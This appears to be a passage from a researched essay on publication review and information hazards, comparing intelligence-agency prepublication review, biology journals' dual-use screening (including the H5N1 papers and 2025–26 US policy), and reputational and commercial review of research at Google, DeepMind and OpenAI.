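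Timothy Edgar, another former intelligence official, said that reviewers had cut widely discussed facts from his book on surveillance. He did not appeal, because he did not want to delay publication and hoped to stay on good terms with the reviewers, whom he would need again for his next book. Researchers inside an AI company would have even more reason to avoid a quarrel with the person who reviews all their papers.

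Hedley reports that authors appealed only three of more than 600 reviews in two years. He credits negotiation for the low number, and many authors probably were satisfied. But he also mentions a man who had spent two years writing about a life he could not reveal, and who was left to consider rewriting it as the life of an investment consultant. The appeal count does not include people who give up on a book in this way.

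The prospect of review keeps other authors from starting some pieces, as Edgar said it had done to him. Goldsmith and Hathaway think such self-censorship is a much larger problem than the cuts, though they concede that nobody can document its size. Appeals also provide no evidence of the opposite error, because authors don't appeal when a reviewer fails to remove a secret.

Readers can occasionally check a reviewer's work without an appeal. In 2010 a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer published a war memoir that the Defense Department had not reviewed. The department bought up copies, but some reached the public. When a censored second edition appeared, readers compared the two and found that the censors had removed "SIGINT", a common abbreviation for signals intelligence. As with *Spycatcher*, the attempt to suppress the book drew attention to it. The comparison covers only one book,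 but it shows every cut, not just those an author chose to contest.

### Pressure to clear a book or to stop it

Powerful authors can get faster reviews. In early 2014 the State Department began reviewing *Hard Choices*, the memoir of Hillary Clinton, who had led the department until the previous year. The conservative group Judicial Watch later obtained emails between the reviewers and published extracts in *State Department Documents Reveal Rushed Approval of Hillary Clinton Memoir*. One official warned colleagues that if they were late, "you may get a high-level Department official call". Staff had three working days to respond to the chapter on the 2012 attack in Benghazi. Freedom of the Press Foundation says the department returned the manuscript in two months, compared with years for some other authors.

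The emails are good evidence that pressure made the review faster, but weaker evidence that it made the review more lenient. Judicial Watch says that an official was worried about classified information in the chapter on Iran, but the extracts do not show that the published chapter contained any. Barzilai's year-long review is not a fair comparison because his book also went to the CIA, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. He says that the State Department eventually approves almost every request, so the pressure may have helped Clinton mainly by saving time.

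The reviewer of a memoir by John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, came under pressure to delay clearing it. Ellen Knight, a career official, led the review. According to her lawyer's letter to the court, as summarised in ABA Journal's *Political appointee intervened in review of Bolton book* (2020), the first draft contained a great deal of classified information. Her team worked through it with Bolton for four months, until she was satisfied that none remained. The National Security Council's lawyers then told her to wait and to tell Bolton that the review was still going on.

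Meanwhile Michael Ellis, a political appointee, carried out a second review. He was trained in classification review only after he had finished. Knight said that he did not consider whether information was already public and that the review's purpose was to block the book. She refused to sign a statement supporting the government's lawsuit. She had expected a permanent job at the council, but superiors later told her she had no future there.

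Knight may still have missed something. The judge refused to stop the book because more than 200,000 copies had already shipped, but after reading secret evidence he thought Bolton had probably endangered national security. That evidence came from the government, which wanted to suppress the book. Cases like this make it hard for outsiders to tell a politically motivated block from a justified one, because the same passage can both embarrass a president and reveal a secret.

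Less famous authors suspect similar motives. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, has sent the agency nine books. Reviews typically took less than two months, but *Whistleblower at the CIA* took eleven. He believes every change was meant to spare the agency embarrassment. A former senior intelligence official told Goldsmith and Hathaway that authors whose work pleases the CIA may get preferential treatment. If these accounts are accurate, some overblocking comes from officials protecting the agency's reputation rather than from excessive fear of a leak. But authors cannot see the reviewers' reasons, and a critical book about secret operations may also take longer to check.

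### The government's case

Supporters of the system point to the harm that disclosure can do. A careless sentence can expose an informant, who may die as a result. Hedley says that revealing what officers learn about sources and methods could lead to the loss of lives, resources and access to critical information. When the harm, H, is that large, a low blocking threshold is right, and reviewers will block many harmless passages.

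Authors are also badly placed to judge what their manuscripts reveal. Someone who knew one part of an operation may not realise that a date in the manuscript, combined with a place name in another book, identifies a source. Defense Department rules therefore cover unclassified facts that could reveal a secret when put together. In the CIA article that Intelligence Community News reproduced, the board's chairman says it catches secrets that authors did not know were classified.

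No single reviewer can see every combination of facts, which is a good reason to send drafts to several agencies. But each additional agency can also block harmless work. Barzilai says the State Department will not overrule another agency that calls something classified, however weak the claim.

The government also has an answer to authors who complain that reviewers cut public information. Hedley points out that readers give more weight to a former CIA officer than to a newspaper, so an officer who repeats a rumour may confirm it. The Second Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, likewise held in a case about a former CIA officer's memoir that public disclosure does not by itself declassify a fact. Finding a deleted fact in a newspaper is therefore evidence of overblocking but not proof. The government's argument is much weaker for Barzilai's map, which the Defense Department had published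 itself.

Courts have repeatedly sided with the agencies. The Supreme Court upheld a CIA secrecy agreement in 1980. In 2021 Niemeyer and two other appeals judges rejected a challenge from Edgar, Immerman, Goodman and two other former employees. The judges held that the agencies' systems were a reasonable way to protect secrets and that people who sign secrecy agreements accept review. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* page.

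These rulings settle whether the system is lawful, not how often reviewers are wrong. Niemeyer did not examine whether particular cuts were necessary, but he accepted that the authors' self-censorship was reasonable enough to let them bring the case.

Goldsmith and Hathaway agree that review sometimes catches secrets that a conscientious author has missed, but they object that agencies try to accept no risk at all. In the formula for the blocking threshold, a threshold of zero is right only if needless cuts do no harm. They also doubt that strict review prevents as many leaks as it seems to. Authors write on ordinary computers and send in drafts by unclassified email, so a skilled hacker could get at a secret before any reviewer does. Overblocking can also cause missed hazards, because a slow, strict process drives some people to avoid review altogether. Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine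 officer who joined Edgar's lawsuit, published a memoir without submitting it and had no plans to submit anything else.

### Directive 711 and its clarification

In July 2024 the Director of National Intelligence signed Intelligence Community Directive 711, the first rules on prepublication review for all American intelligence agencies. The text appears with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025). Under the directive, agencies must record the reason for each decision, give the author one combined written answer, and let authors appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker. Elizabeth Goitein and John Fitzpatrick, a former National Security Council official, write in Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* that at least half of agencies'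 earlier policies did not provide for appeals.

The directive also stops an intelligence agency from disciplining authors for publishing what it has approved. Previously, an author who followed every instruction could still face punishment if the reviewer had missed a secret. The change is fairer to authors, but it could make reviewers more cautious, because they can no longer share the blame for a leak with the author.

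Goitein and Fitzpatrick think the most serious omission is a firm deadline. Agencies must "strive" to finish within 30 business days, or 90 for a book. An agency that runs late only has to tell the author why and send regular updates. The Knight Institute had proposed limits of three to 30 days, depending on length, and other experts would treat a missed deadline as permission to publish. Delay would then have consequences for the agency. Judging by the FDA's experience, agencies might also rush decisions just before the deadline.

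The first version of the rules also said that authors must submit anything that a "fully-informed person" might reasonably think came from classified intelligence. Goldsmith and Hathaway objected that no author can know what a fully informed person would conclude, so cautious authors would have to submit almost everything. Under the January 2025 clarification, authors who think their work is unclassified need to submit it only if they believe an informed intelligence professional might reasonably disagree. In Just Security's *A Step in the Right Direction for Prepublication Review* (2025), Goldsmith and Hathaway call this a major improvement but still find it vague. Authors who guess wrong remain liable for any secret they reveal, so they still have a reason to submit too much.

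The new record-keeping may be the most useful change for measuring error. Agencies must log when each manuscript arrived, how long it was, when the author got an answer, and whether an appeal succeeded. They must send these figures to the Director's office every year, and the office must oversee an audit of each agency at least once every five years. The directive also called for progress reports to the Director by July 2025 and July 2026. An auditor could use the records to calculate how many authors appeal and how many win, which can't be learned from individual cases like Immerman's. But agencies don't have to log the number of cuts in each manuscript or whether a cleared book later did any harm. The directive also sets no penalty for needless cuts, so a reviewer who cuts too much could still meet every target by finishing on time.

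## Dual-use biology reviewers: few refusals and what they mean

Biology journals, like government secrecy reviewers, check manuscripts for information that could help an attacker. Secrecy reviewers are known for cutting too much, but journals almost never refuse a paper for being too dangerous. They may be approving papers without real scrutiny, or they may receive very few that deserve refusal.

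### How journals look for dangerous papers

In February 2003, after anthrax letters had killed five people in the United States, 32 journal editors issued a joint statement on security. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that the statement asked scientists and editors to withhold data that could help people make biological weapons, and that it also asked editors to keep papers detailed enough for other scientists to check. Those requests conflict when the method is the dangerous part of the paper.

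The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which had helped to bring the editors together, screens papers in several steps. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how its 16 journals do it:

1. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words, including the names of germs and toxins on a US government control list.
2. People also read the manuscript with a set of questions about possible misuse.
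3. The editor-in-chief looks at any manuscript that either check has flagged.
4. The hardest cases can go to a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government.

By February 2023 these journals had never refused a paper, or cut anything from one, because of possible misuse. They had published some papers alongside an editorial.

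Most journals do much less. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and colleagues surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, 7.7% of those (about 12) had a written policy on papers open to misuse, and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had reviewed papers of this kind without having heard the term "dual use". Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Journals with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to reply, so the true shares may be lower.

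Refusals are rare elsewhere too. Another survey covered 127 chief editors in 27 countries, and none reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds. But only 11 of them had any experience of security review, so the absence of refusals is not evidence about the judgement of the other 116.

Nightingale describes an exception in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*. At an international meeting in 2008, one editor said her journal had refused two papers because it could not resolve its concerns about them. One author had declined to make the changes she wanted and later published the paper elsewhere.

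An editor who expects this has little reason to refuse. Suppose, as before, that a missed hazard does 100 units of harm and a wrongful block loses 5, and that there is an 80% chance another journal will publish whatever this one refuses. On average, refusing a hazardous paper then prevents only 20 units of harm, and refusing a harmless one loses only 1. The right blocking threshold is still 4.8%, because both figures have shrunk by the same proportion, but the editor still has the same quarrel with the author for a fifth of the benefit.

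Editors at the 2008 meeting disliked being the only gatekeepers and wanted checks to begin when scientists apply for funding. Three British funders had introduced such checks in 2005, though *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that institutions said little publicly about how they made their assessments. In September 2015, American institutions began screening proposals involving 15 dangerous germs and toxins.

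The count of refusals can also miss hazardous papers that are rejected for poor science. In a review of journal practices, NSABB (2010) found no journal with a policy on papers that raise security concerns but fail on scientific merit. The journal records an ordinary rejection, and the author can submit the paper to another journal, whose editors may not screen for misuse. The same review reported "few instances of concern", but that was a preliminary finding after discussions with only three publishers.

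*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* says that when editors worry about a paper, they almost always publish it in full, typically after asking for more detail on safety precautions. It attributes this partly to a 1985 presidential directive under which the results of basic research are either open or classified. Authors can still agree to leave something out, as the botulinum researchers did in 2013, but the government can't easily make them.

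*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the best-known disputes, including those over the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and the synthesis of horsepox. Reviewers ended up favouring publication in all of them, though in one case they first voted against it. The list may be unrepresentative, because a paper that an editor quietly refuses is unlikely to cause a well-known dispute.

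### The H5N1 decision

In 2011 two teams funded by NIH showed that H5N1 bird flu could be altered to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

The severity of a possible outbreak was also uncertain. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* gives the official count at the time as 577 confirmed human infections and 340 deaths, a death rate of 59%. Some scientists argued that the true rate was much lower because people with mild infections never reached a hospital. Others defended a rate between 30% and 80%.

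The public heard about the work before either paper appeared. Fouchier told an influenza conference about his results and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, alarmed headlines followed, and some respected biosecurity experts objected to publication.

The journals' editors had asked NSABB for advice. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously in December 2011 that neither paper should appear in full, though the journals could publish them without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board judged that the danger of misuse outweighed the benefits, such as better vaccines or earlier warning of dangerous mutations in wild birds. Its chair said that people with a legitimate need for the details should still get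 them.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers agreed to stop work of this kind for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* says that the researchers defended the safety and value of their studies but acknowledged the intense public debate. The pause lasted about a year. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting of influenza researchers and public health officials supported full publication.

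The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

Part of the explanation is that the members had new information. Fouchier's revised paper made clear, for example, that the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it. The original recommendation was also hard to carry out, because nobody had a system for giving the redacted details to some scientists and keeping them from everyone else. That left the members with a choice closer to publishing everything or nothing.

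Some members also felt pressured. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH in a letter that soon leaked. He wrote that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result they got. NIH had paid for both studies and ran the board's office, so it had an interest in a decision that would end the dispute. Osterholm disagreed with the outcome, which gave him a reason to find fault with the process, but he had also seen the meeting firsthand.

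Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the board, compared the debate to the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and then quarrel over what it is (Ehrlich, 2014, *H5N1*). Her account suggests that people disagreed because each saw only part of the problem, which could happen even if nobody feared blame.

The votes fit a mixture of these accounts. Pressure might explain why the board moved towards publication on both papers, but members who had simply given in to it would probably have treated the papers alike. The split over Fouchier's paper suggests that many were still judging the contents. The December vote is just as hard to interpret, because the members' caution may have come from frightening headlines or from a sober comparison between a possible pandemic and a few months' delay.

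The case is also unusual because the block, which may have been wrong, was visible. Influenza researchers knew what the papers were about and who was withholding them, and they could complain publicly. Most researchers whose papers are blocked inside a company cannot do that. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since, but that doesn't prove the second vote was right.

### What a low refusal rate can mean

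Suppose one paper in 1,000 is hazardous, and a reviewer catches 90% of hazardous papers and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 papers, the reviewer would refuse, on average, 0.9 hazardous papers and 9.99 harmless ones. About ten of every 11 refusals would be wrong, because harmless papers are so much more common that even a 1% error rate among them produces most of the refusals.

The reviewer might still be right to refuse all 11. A paper this reviewer objects to has an 8.3% (0.9/10.89) chance of being hazardous, which is above the 4.8% threshold. If the reviewer wrongly objected to 2% of harmless papers instead of 1%, the chance would fall to 4.3%, and releasing the papers would be better than refusing them on that evidence alone. A journal that flags papers by keyword is likely to have an error rate far higher than 2%, so it should flag many papers, look again and refuse very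 few, as ASM's procedure does.

The refusal rate therefore says little about how many hazards get through. The table shows four invented offices that each receive 10,000 papers.

| Office | Hazardous papers received | Hazardous papers refused | Harmless papers refused | Total refused | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 10 | 9 | 100 | 109 | 1 |
| Careful reviewer with a second check | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
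| Careless reviewer | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Authors hold back nine hazards in ten themselves | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | about 10 | 0.1 |

Three of the offices refuse about one paper in 1,000. One misses nine hazards, another misses one, and the third will probably miss none.

A record of no refusals does rule some things out. If ASM's journals had received only 10,000 papers since 2003, a very low figure for 16 journals, the reviewer in the first row would have refused about 109 of them. The society's reviewers are not refusing harmless papers at anything like that rate. If one paper in 1,000 were hazardous, even a reviewer who caught 90% of hazards and never refused a harmless paper would have refused about nine, and the chance of refusing none would be about one in 8,000.

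So either hazardous papers are much rarer than one in 1,000 at these journals, or the reviewers miss them, or authors deal with the danger before a refusal becomes necessary. Authors may decide not to submit, as in the stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after the mousepox paper, or they may have changed the project years earlier because a funder objected. ASM's record is therefore good evidence that its reviewers don't refuse too many papers, but weak evidence about whether they rubber-stamp them.

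How reviewers work is more informative than how often they refuse. ASM's journals and the editors in Resnik's survey both refuse almost nothing, but ASM's use several checks and rely on their own experts, while some of the surveyed editors didn't know what dual use meant. The experts on ASM's committee could still be too lenient towards fellow scientists, but only someone who examined the papers they cleared could find out. Resnik has called for journals to be more open about these reviews. Publishing how many papers were flagged, revised and withdrawn would help, but it wouldn't reveal hazards that nobody noticed. To check for those, an auditor would have to reread a sample of approved papers or submit invented ones, as investigators have done with ethics boards.

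### American policy since May 2025

The US government has recently moved towards much stricter control, mostly over which experiments it funds rather than what scientists publish. A 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, would have combined the rules on dual-use research with those on gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger properties. Universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

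Until then, agencies were to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, said that the agency would end its support for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. NIH would accept no requests for exceptions. Scientists had until 30 June to review their projects and report any that NIH had missed.

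By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. The group said most of these used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists drugs, survives treatment or evades the immune system. In a letter, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

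The dispute over this list is the best evidence that political attention led officials to flag more projects. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, said that Memoli had overruled NIH's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts considered safe. NIH said, in a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that staff at its infectious disease institute had listed projects that might fall under the order, then "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did and shortened the list. According to NIH, Memoli then ordered them to submit the full list.

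The two sides disagree about whether Memoli was right but agree that he restored projects the staff had removed. His instruction lowered the threshold from research that was dangerous to research that might be dangerous. The staff had kept to a higher threshold until someone overruled them, so the episode is evidence of pressure from above rather than of reviewers growing timid on their own. NIH's leaders had to answer to the White House for any project they left out, but the White House was unlikely to punish them for pausing a harmless one.

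A short pause while experts sorted the projects might have done little damage, but the 120 days ran out in early September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. The ASM led a letter protesting that the suspensions were holding back treatments and tests for infectious diseases. Unlike most victims of a wrongful block, the scientists who had lost money knew exactly what officials had blocked, but their protests did not end the pause quickly.

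The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), dated 20 July, came more than ten months late and replaces the 2024 policy and the older rules behind it. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, points out that it drops the limited list of germs and instead bases review on what could follow from the research. This closes the gap that Lewis and colleagues had criticised, which let dangerous work on unlisted organisms escape review. It also leaves more to reviewers' judgement, so fear of blame can influence their decisions more.

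Under the new policy, federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might qualify as dangerous, scientists must say so in writing, and a single national board then decides whether to recommend it, normally within 90 days. This requirement applies only if relevant experts consider the possibility more than trivial. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

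Under the policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The scientist's institution can face the same penalty. There is no penalty for reporting a harmless project.

This does not mean that everyone will report too much. Suppose reporting a project delays a laboratory by three months, and a scientist who wrongly fails to report one loses five years of funding if an auditor notices. The national board may check up to 25% of the projects that scientists have declared safe. If it checks the full 25%, a scientist who cares only about funding should report any project with more than a 20% chance of counting as dangerous. If it checks only 5%, that scientist would never gain by reporting. The policy sets no minimum for these checks, so the incentive to report could be strong or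 almost absent. Scientists may also expect colleagues to expose them, or fear that they will lose the whole grant if they report.

Those random checks could provide an estimate of how many hazards scientists fail to report, which the journals' records lack. The board's decisions on reported projects would show how many reports were needless. The board must publish a yearly account of its recommendations, with sensitive details removed.

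It will take time to learn whether the new system is less cautious than the pause. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* said the flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. One critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The policy changes little for journals. It says editors "could consider" stricter review of worrying papers, but it doesn't require them to do so or to report how many they refuse.

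## Reputation and commercial interest in AI companies' publication review

An AI company often reviews research about its own products, whereas biology journals do not sell the pathogens their papers describe. The lawyers, policy staff and communications staff who read the drafts are there partly to protect the company. Some researchers say these colleagues care more about the company's image than about danger to the public.

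### An embarrassing paper and a dangerous one

A critical article may appear within days of a paper's release. It names the company and counts against the communications department's results. Misuse of the research may come years later and hurt strangers. Even a conscientious communications officer can therefore pay most attention to bad publicity, although misuse is the more serious danger.

Suppose a company is reviewing two papers. The first is an evaluation showing that the company's chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in poor English. Almost nobody could misuse this finding, and clinics that use the chatbot need to know it. The second describes a way to train a program that finds weaknesses in computer networks at a tenth of the usual cost. The method would impress journalists, but criminals could also use it.

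A hazard reviewer should ask how much release and refusal would each harm the public. A reviewer who cares only about the company's image compares the likely damage from bad publicity with what the company gains from publishing, such as prestige and job applicants. The table uses the earlier figures of 100 units of harm from a missed hazard and 5 from a wrongful block. The other numbers are also invented, and the company's units are separate from the public's.

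| | Chatbot evaluation | Network-attack method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that release causes serious harm | 0.1% | 20% |
| Average public loss if released | 0.1 | 20 |
| Average public loss if blocked | 5 | 4 |
| **Better decision for the public** | **Release** | **Block** |
| Chance of bad publicity | 60% | 1% |
| Cost to the company of bad publicity | 10 | 50 |
| Average publicity cost if released | 6 | 0.5 |
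| Company's gain from publishing | 1 | 3 |
| **Better decision for the company's image** | **Block** | **Release** |

The network-attack method has only a 1% chance of causing bad publicity because the example assumes that investigators trace one misuse in 20 back to the paper. If they traced more than 30%, the average publicity cost would exceed 3 and the company would block the paper out of self-interest. Better tracing would not help the chatbot evaluation, though, because its finding is embarrassing even if nobody misuses it.

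The two kinds of reviewer would also ask for different changes. A reviewer worried about criminals would remove the working details of the method, while one worried about bad publicity would remove the product's name or soften the finding. Outsiders who can compare a draft with the published paper may therefore learn more about the reviewer's motives from these changes than from a refusal rate.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

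In December 2020, Dave and Dastin of Reuters described a new review procedure at Google, based on internal web pages, correspondence, drafts, and interviews with current and former employees. Google already checked papers for trade secrets. Three employees said that since June it had also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain "sensitive topics".

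According to an internal Google page, seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Reputation was therefore one of the official concerns. The dozens of listed topics included face analysis and location data, which criminals or governments could misuse. They also included the oil industry, insurance, and bias in Google's own services, which are harder to explain as dangers to the public.

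Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. Its article describes changes to these papers:

- **Recommendation systems.** A draft raised concerns that the technology behind services such as YouTube can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". They removed all references to Google products, and the published paper says instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.
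- **Translation.** One source said that company reviewers had asked the authors to soften a reference to mistakes made by Google Translate.
- **Memorised text.** Researchers found that AI could reproduce personal data and copyrighted material from the internet, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they published the finding but removed a discussion of how it might involve breaches of copyright or European privacy law.

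The deleted passages probably would not have helped anyone hurt people. The memorised-text paper is the most revealing case because its finding could help someone extract private information, yet the reported cut dealt with legal risk. Developers also needed to know about the problem to fix it, so the paper's release does not show that reviewers missed a hazard.

The manager who asked for a positive tone added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". The final paper on recommendation systems seems to have changed in more than tone. Its authors may have gone further than the manager wanted because they were guessing what would get the paper approved. In that case, a mild request from a senior colleague could lead authors to remove more than a formal list of cuts would.

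Four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was beginning to interfere with important studies of technology's harms. One of them, the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, let Reuters use her name and warned of "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the story.

Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, who left that month. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of AI that imitates human language. Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president speaking for Google, said the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. A peer reviewer might make the same criticism, but would not usually work for a company that sells the technology. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

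Dean also said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three altered papers are few by comparison, but Reuters could count only the changes that someone revealed. A researcher who dropped a topic after talking to the public relations team would have left no draft for a reporter to compare. The review may have its largest effect on papers that are never written, as with former intelligence officers who never start a book.

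### Google DeepMind's embargo

By 2025, complaints about publication review concerned competition as well as criticism of the company. That April, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's lead.

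Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says the delays affected papers on generative AI, which DeepMind considered "strategic" or sensitive.

DeepMind blocked some papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main AI model, and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. In some cases, it blocked work on weaknesses in other companies' systems because it did not want to seem "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as the competitor.

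Commercial rivalry alone does not easily explain that last decision, since one might expect a company trying to beat OpenAI to publicise OpenAI's weaknesses. DeepMind's managers may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or feared that OpenAI would publish Gemini's weaknesses in return. In either case, the decision would protect the company's image without necessarily helping it sell anything.

A paper on a competitor's weaknesses is also the closest real parallel to the invented jailbreak paper. Blocking it could have been the right decision, because attackers read such papers too. But a reviewer worried about attackers could have told OpenAI privately, waited for a fix and then published. If DeepMind warned OpenAI, the block may have done little harm beyond depriving other developers of a useful lesson. If it didn't, OpenAI's users may have stayed exposed because publishing would have looked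 unfriendly.

DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research with academics, and ITdaily reports that DeepMind acknowledged the change in policy. That reply does not settle the argument, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that would embarrass it. The scientists' accounts also do not show what share of papers DeepMind delayed or blocked.

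A commercial embargo can be hard to tell from a safety delay. A safety delay should end once the danger has shrunk, for instance because developers have repaired a flaw, while a commercial embargo should end once competitors can no longer gain much from the paper. In both cases the company tells the author to wait six months, and readers outside the company do not know the paper exists.

The Next Web also quotes an outside critic, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian startup that makes an AI tool for scientists. She doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its widely used program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. Her company has an interest in open research, and her comment is a prediction rather than evidence of a blocked paper. Still, her example shows that an embargo could hurt scientists in other fields, who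 may depend on a method without competing with Google.

### OpenAI's research on the economy

OpenAI's dispute concerned economic research that no attacker would want. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings on the damage AI might do to the economy. *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, on beSpacific, quotes the Wired article, in which four anonymous sources said the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. As an example of the disputed findings, Gizmodo mentions figures on the jobs that AI might replace.

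One of the two was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025 and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". METR's *Tom Cunningham* page confirms that he worked on the OpenAI team and helped write research on how people use ChatGPT. He was therefore in a position to know about the team's work, but Wired heard about his message from other people.

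OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope. Futurism's *Closed Book* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff soon after Cunningham left that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". Kwon said his view was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". His message fits both accounts. But if managers expected every problem to come with a solution, they would delay bad news more than good news, even if they never told anyone to hide a result.

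OpenAI also brings in outside economists. Its website says that its part-time economists in residence, who include university professors, lead their own work, and that the company supports "independent inquiry". This arrangement could make it harder to suppress an unwelcome finding, provided the economists can publish without the company's approval.

A forecast of job losses is not an information hazard in the usual sense, because it doesn't help anyone commit a crime. But a reviewer could argue that it might frighten workers or lead to a badly designed law, and Bostrom's definition of the term is broad enough to include such harms. A company could therefore describe almost any unwelcome finding as hazardous, which is one reason to make reviewers record why they blocked each paper.

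### The case for letting these staff review papers

Lawyers and communications staff can improve a paper by catching an incorrect description of a product, or a headline that will make people believe something the authors never claimed. Computer scientists are not usually experts on European privacy law, so a lawyer could have had a good reason to remove their legal conclusions from the memorised-text paper. The cut would also have protected Google, since an opponent in court could quote the company's own researchers. The deleted words alone do not show which purpose mattered more.

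Companies may also keep trade secrets. Google's researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, but Sherwood News notes that Google was then slow to profit from it. A company that had to give every discovery to its competitors might pay for less research. Scientists who join a commercial laboratory can expect some secrecy, although those who joined DeepMind when it published more freely have a better reason to complain.

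Commercial secrecy can protect the public by accident. DeepMind's embargo probably delays some of the kind of information that Conjecture's policy was meant to hold back, and people who share Conjecture's fears might welcome the delay whatever its motive. But a company that keeps a method secret for profit has no reason to continue once publishing becomes more profitable, even if the method is still just as dangerous.

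Fear of bad publicity can also substitute fairly well for concern about harm, if the harm would be visible. A communications officer who imagines a newspaper story about a fraud carried out with the company's program is doing a rough hazard review. The substitution fails when the harm is slow, spread over many people or hard to trace.

The documented cases support the claim that such staff protect the company's image, but not that they put it before public danger. The cases include harmless passages that authors removed or softened, and papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked because they made Gemini look bad. None shows staff approving a dangerous method because it was impressive, so the network-attack example remains a prediction. The lack of such cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen, since authors seldom report a lenient review.

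Reviewers' incentives may depend heavily on whom they work for. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying and public policy work. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* said the plan raised fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

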